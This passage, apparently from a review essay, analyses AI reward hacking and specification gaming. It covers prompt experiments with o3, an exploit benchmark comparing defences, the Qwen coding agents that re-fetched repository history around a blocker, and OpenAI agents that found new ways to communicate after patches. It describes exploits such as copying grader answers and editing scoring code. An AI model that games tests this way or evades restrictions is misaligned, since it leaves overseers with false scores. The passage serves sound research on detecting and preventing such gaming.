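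| Model | Programs for graphics processors | Scheduling, packing and similar problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |

The second column of rates comes from only ten tasks, and its margins of error are large, so the reversal is only suggestive.

The studies also differ in how they measure capability. An MMLU score mostly reflects academic knowledge and is a poor measure of whether a model can design a large program. Solving competition problems is closer to the relevant skill, but then the capability score and the gaming rate both come from the same benchmark. Release date reflects both capability and every change in a developer's training methods. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often has a similar problem, because that model's training also differed from that of the others.

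A single model can greatly change the measured correlation between capability and gaming. Across the twelve models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the correlation between average hack rate and average hack-free win rate is 0.33. It falls to 0.08 without Gemma 4 31B, which seldom hacked and won far fewer games than the rest.

To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would need models that differ in size but share the same training, tasks that range from easy to unsolvable, and a separate measure of honest skill. The experiment by Beigi and colleagues meets the first requirement best, but its three model sizes all fall on the rising part of the curve. Comparing one model at different reasoning efforts keeps its weights fixed but covers a much narrower range of ability than comparing a small model with a leading one.

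## What happens when specifications are tightened

Another way to study completeness is to keep the model fixed and change the task's tests, environment or instructions. With the C compiler that looked up stored answers, for example, the principal could add tests that use new programs, remove the existing compiler that supplied the answers, or tell the agent not to store outputs.

The instruction and the new tests both make the specification more complete, though only the tests raise coverage. Removing the existing compiler limits what the agent can do but doesn't make the specification more complete. Any of these three changes can reduce gaming, so a lower gaming rate doesn't show that the specification has improved.

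### Adding instructions

In 2025, METR gave OpenAI's o3 the same task with five different prompts. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Added to the prompt | Runs in which o3 hacked |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All five rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 runs per prompt. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% rate would be about 56% to 94%, and even the difference between 70% and 95% could be due to chance. None of the additions came close to stopping the hacking, and it isn't clear whether any helped. Ulurmak and Kurban also caution that METR's cases are examples from particular tasks and agent software, not estimates of how common gaming is.

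*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* describes a small replication by a software engineer. The task was to speed up a training script while keeping the resulting model almost identical to a reference model. An agent can cheat by copying the reference model and skipping the training. An AI judge found that o3 hacked in all ten runs. Forbidding it to copy the reference model made no difference, and neither did rewriting the prompt as a casual request from a colleague. But when the prompt included a warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 hacked in only three of ten runs.

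That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the engineer tested only one task and checked the judge on only a few examples. The ban on copying had already made clear what the principal wanted, so the warning added little about that, but it did give o3 a reason to expect a lower score from cheating. This fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3 increasingly favoured its grader's preferences over those of users. If a system gives the intended objective little weight, an instruction may work mainly by changing the score the system expects.

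Instructions have had mixed effects on later models. Strict wording nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating on Zhong and colleagues' contradictory competition problems but did not do so on their repair tasks. Prasad and colleagues' general warning helped only slightly, while Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success with prompts that named the specific exploit. Rogero reports that models sometimes ignore such instructions even when they mention them in their written reasoning.

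### Hardening the environment

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents four kinds of realistic tasks that they can do honestly: preparing data and training a model on it, tracing faults in service logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. The exploit rate counts attempts to cheat, such as reading the grader's files, editing the scoring code or inventing the results of a skipped step. In one task, an agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 instead found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls.

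Each task has a standard variant and a hard one. The hard variants have more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks.

| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
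| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Skill at these tasks doesn't determine the exploit rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeed about equally often, but their exploit rates are near opposite ends of the range.

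Thaman detected exploits with fixed rules and checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Of the flagged runs, 47 contained real exploits, and none of the unflagged runs did. But with a sample that small, up to about 7% of all unflagged runs could still contain an exploit, and nine of the thirteen models had standard exploit rates lower than that.

Thaman then tested four defences, separately and together, and averaged the results over all models.

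| Defence | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs: unpredictable names or codes that later steps must carry forward | 5.2% |
| Step verification: the grader checks intermediate results | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access: the agent can't see the grader's files | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries: stricter parsing of answers and protected scoring files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Reduced file access only removes exploits, and step verification mainly improves the score, yet they lowered the rate by similar amounts. Hardened boundaries do some of both. (The 6.5% must come from a different mix of runs than the table of models, where the standard rates average 4.6%.)

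Task success fell only slightly, from 83.2% without the defences to 82.8% with all four. A separate hidden check determines success, so faked work could fail with or without the defences. The defences therefore didn't noticeably hinder honest work, but this doesn't show that every agent that had been cheating went on to solve its task honestly.

The four defences' separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, but together they achieved a reduction of 5.7, so their effects overlapped. If agents had simply switched to another exploit whenever one was closed, each defence alone would have achieved little, and the combined reduction would have exceeded the sum. Closing some of the exploits therefore helped a good deal on average, though the fixed rules may have missed new kinds of exploit, in which case the true reduction was smaller.

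All thirteen models hacked more on the hard variants, even though additional hidden checks made the score more complete. A successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls on these variants, compared with 12 on the others. Thaman says the same exploits were available in both and attributes the increase to the honest work being harder. But the hard variants also contain more decoy files, which Thaman elsewhere lists among the information that reduced file access is meant to hide, so some of the increase may come from additional opportunities to cheat.

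Hidden scoring didn't discourage gaming. When Thaman joined tasks into chains, the exploit rate rose sharply at a length of five, the first to include a step graded against data or conditions the agent can't see. Thaman suggests that agents take more shortcuts when they can't check their own work. In *EvilGenie*, hidden tests caught few hacks that an AI judge had missed.

### Same tasks, different training

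Thaman also compared two related models on the same tasks, and this is the DeepSeek comparison that Ulurmak and Kurban cite. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero's was 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

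Two models of the same size can therefore game the same specification at very different rates. The comparison can't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the difference, because R1-Zero also wasn't trained on example answers, which may have taught V3 to follow instructions. It also doesn't separate skill at finding exploits from willingness to use them.

Thaman reports that R1-Zero hacked more than V3 in all four task families, with V3's rates between 0.4% and 0.8%. Those rates are hard to reconcile with the sample sizes, because each family had at most 95 scored runs per model and one exploit would give a rate above 1%. The overall difference between the models is better supported than the results by family.

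The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models that Thaman classes as relying more on reinforcement learning also had higher exploit rates. But Thaman could check the training documentation and weights directly only for the DeepSeek pair.

### Closing one exploit during training

Software repair tasks built from GitHub projects often leak the solution. The project's version history may contain the fix its developers made after someone reported the bug.

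*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a training experiment in which Qwen3-32B still had access to the history of later changes and tended to look up the fix there. MiMo's developers removed the later changes from their own training tasks, then repeatedly checked their model and found no reward hacking.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar fix, but one that the model learned to get around. While training a coding model by reinforcement learning, the team removed the links and labels that led to later changes in the code. As the model became more capable, it learned to reconnect to the online project or download its history by other means. Agents also need internet access to read documentation and install software, so the team couldn't reasonably cut it off. The team instead blocked any command that combined a repository link with a network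 access tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

The team used the blocker when measuring the model's progress on SWE-bench Verified during training, and the average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130. Without the blocker, the model learned to retrieve known solutions, so a rising benchmark score was no longer evidence that it was getting better at repairing software. After inspecting runs by hand, the team concluded that the improved blocker had effectively eliminated reward hacking.

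*The Verification Horizon* distinguishes leaks in the environment itself from shortcuts that depend on what the model does. Developers can look for leaks before training, though there may be several. *Maco-RL* (2026) found models copying answers from version history, build folders and duplicate source directories, and its developers removed all three. Shortcuts that depend on the model's behaviour are harder to list in advance, because a model may learn new ones.

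Rogero argues that AI agents often escalate when developers close one route to cheating. Some of his examples only show that models can find elaborate routes. Anthropic, for instance, documented two successful and sixteen failed attempts to recover answer keys on BrowseComp, in which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking. The Qwen case is better evidence because developers closed an exploit and the same kind of training then produced another. In a similar case Rogero describes, OpenAI removed its agents' administrative access to an internal system and patched the flaws they had used to coordinate, but continued training. Within days the agents had found a new way to communicate through the same system.

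### An omission of known size

In most of these cases, nobody knows how much the score omits. Osei (2026) chooses what it omits in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which are dirty. It can vacuum up dirt, one load at a time, and take it to a bin, or hide the dirt under a rug. The score is a sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, while the intended value is the number of loads delivered to the bin.

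There are two exploits: covering dirt, and vacuuming up a load without delivering it. Each adds 1 to the score and nothing to the intended value, so

gain in score = loads delivered + cells covered + loads left undelivered.

The last two terms are exactly the realised gap. Osei trained one agent on the sensor's score and another with a penalty of 2 for each use of either exploit. The table shows what the two agents' final sensor readings imply.

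| | Sensor score only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in score | 3 | 3 |
| Loads delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |
| Loads left undelivered | 1 | 1 |

The paper's figures are inconsistent. When checking the equation, the paper gives the first agent a score gain of 2, although the sensor reading rose from 20 to 23. It also states that the second agent left no load undelivered, but its calculation includes one undelivered load. The equation still holds with the corrected figures.

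The penalties supply all the information the sensor missed. Subtracting what both exploits added to the score from the total gain leaves exactly the number of loads delivered. A designer who can detect every exploit can therefore already calculate the intended value, but designers of larger systems can seldom do so.

Besides having penalties, the second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, training gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's performance on the true objective fell back towards that of the agent without penalties. So removing the reward for an exploit doesn't guarantee that an agent will do the task honestly if it hasn't learned how.

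The same grid shows why closing one of the two exploits needn't reduce gaming in proportion. Without penalties, the largest possible realised gap is 4, because the robot can cover all four dirty cells. If the designer stops only the covering, the largest gap falls by three-quarters, to 1, because the robot can carry only one load at a time. If the designer stops only the failure to deliver, the largest gap stays at 4.

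### Partial fixes and stronger models

A partial fix seems to work better on a model that has finished training than on one that is still learning. Each of Thaman's defences alone lowered the exploit rate by 20% to 42%. When Beigi and colleagues patched two of three loopholes and continued training, the gaming rate ended only 6% to 25% lower than in the original run, because the model learned to rely on the remaining loophole. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so continued training may not explain the whole difference.

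The earlier formula predicts that tightening a specification helps less for stronger models when several equally difficult exploits are available, but there is less evidence on this. The Qwen case fits the prediction, since the first fix became less effective as the model improved. But the training that made the model more capable also rewarded successful exploits, so it may have made the model more inclined to use them.

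Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models improve, unless evaluators improve too. The published averages can't test this. If all the models had equal numbers of runs, an average exploit rate of 0.8% could mean that one model hacked in 10.4% of its runs and the other twelve never did. If that model were o3, its rate would be only slightly below its standard rate of 11.8%. Separate results for each model would show whether the defences worked as well on o3 as on o3-mini, which also hacked often but succeeded at fewer tasks.
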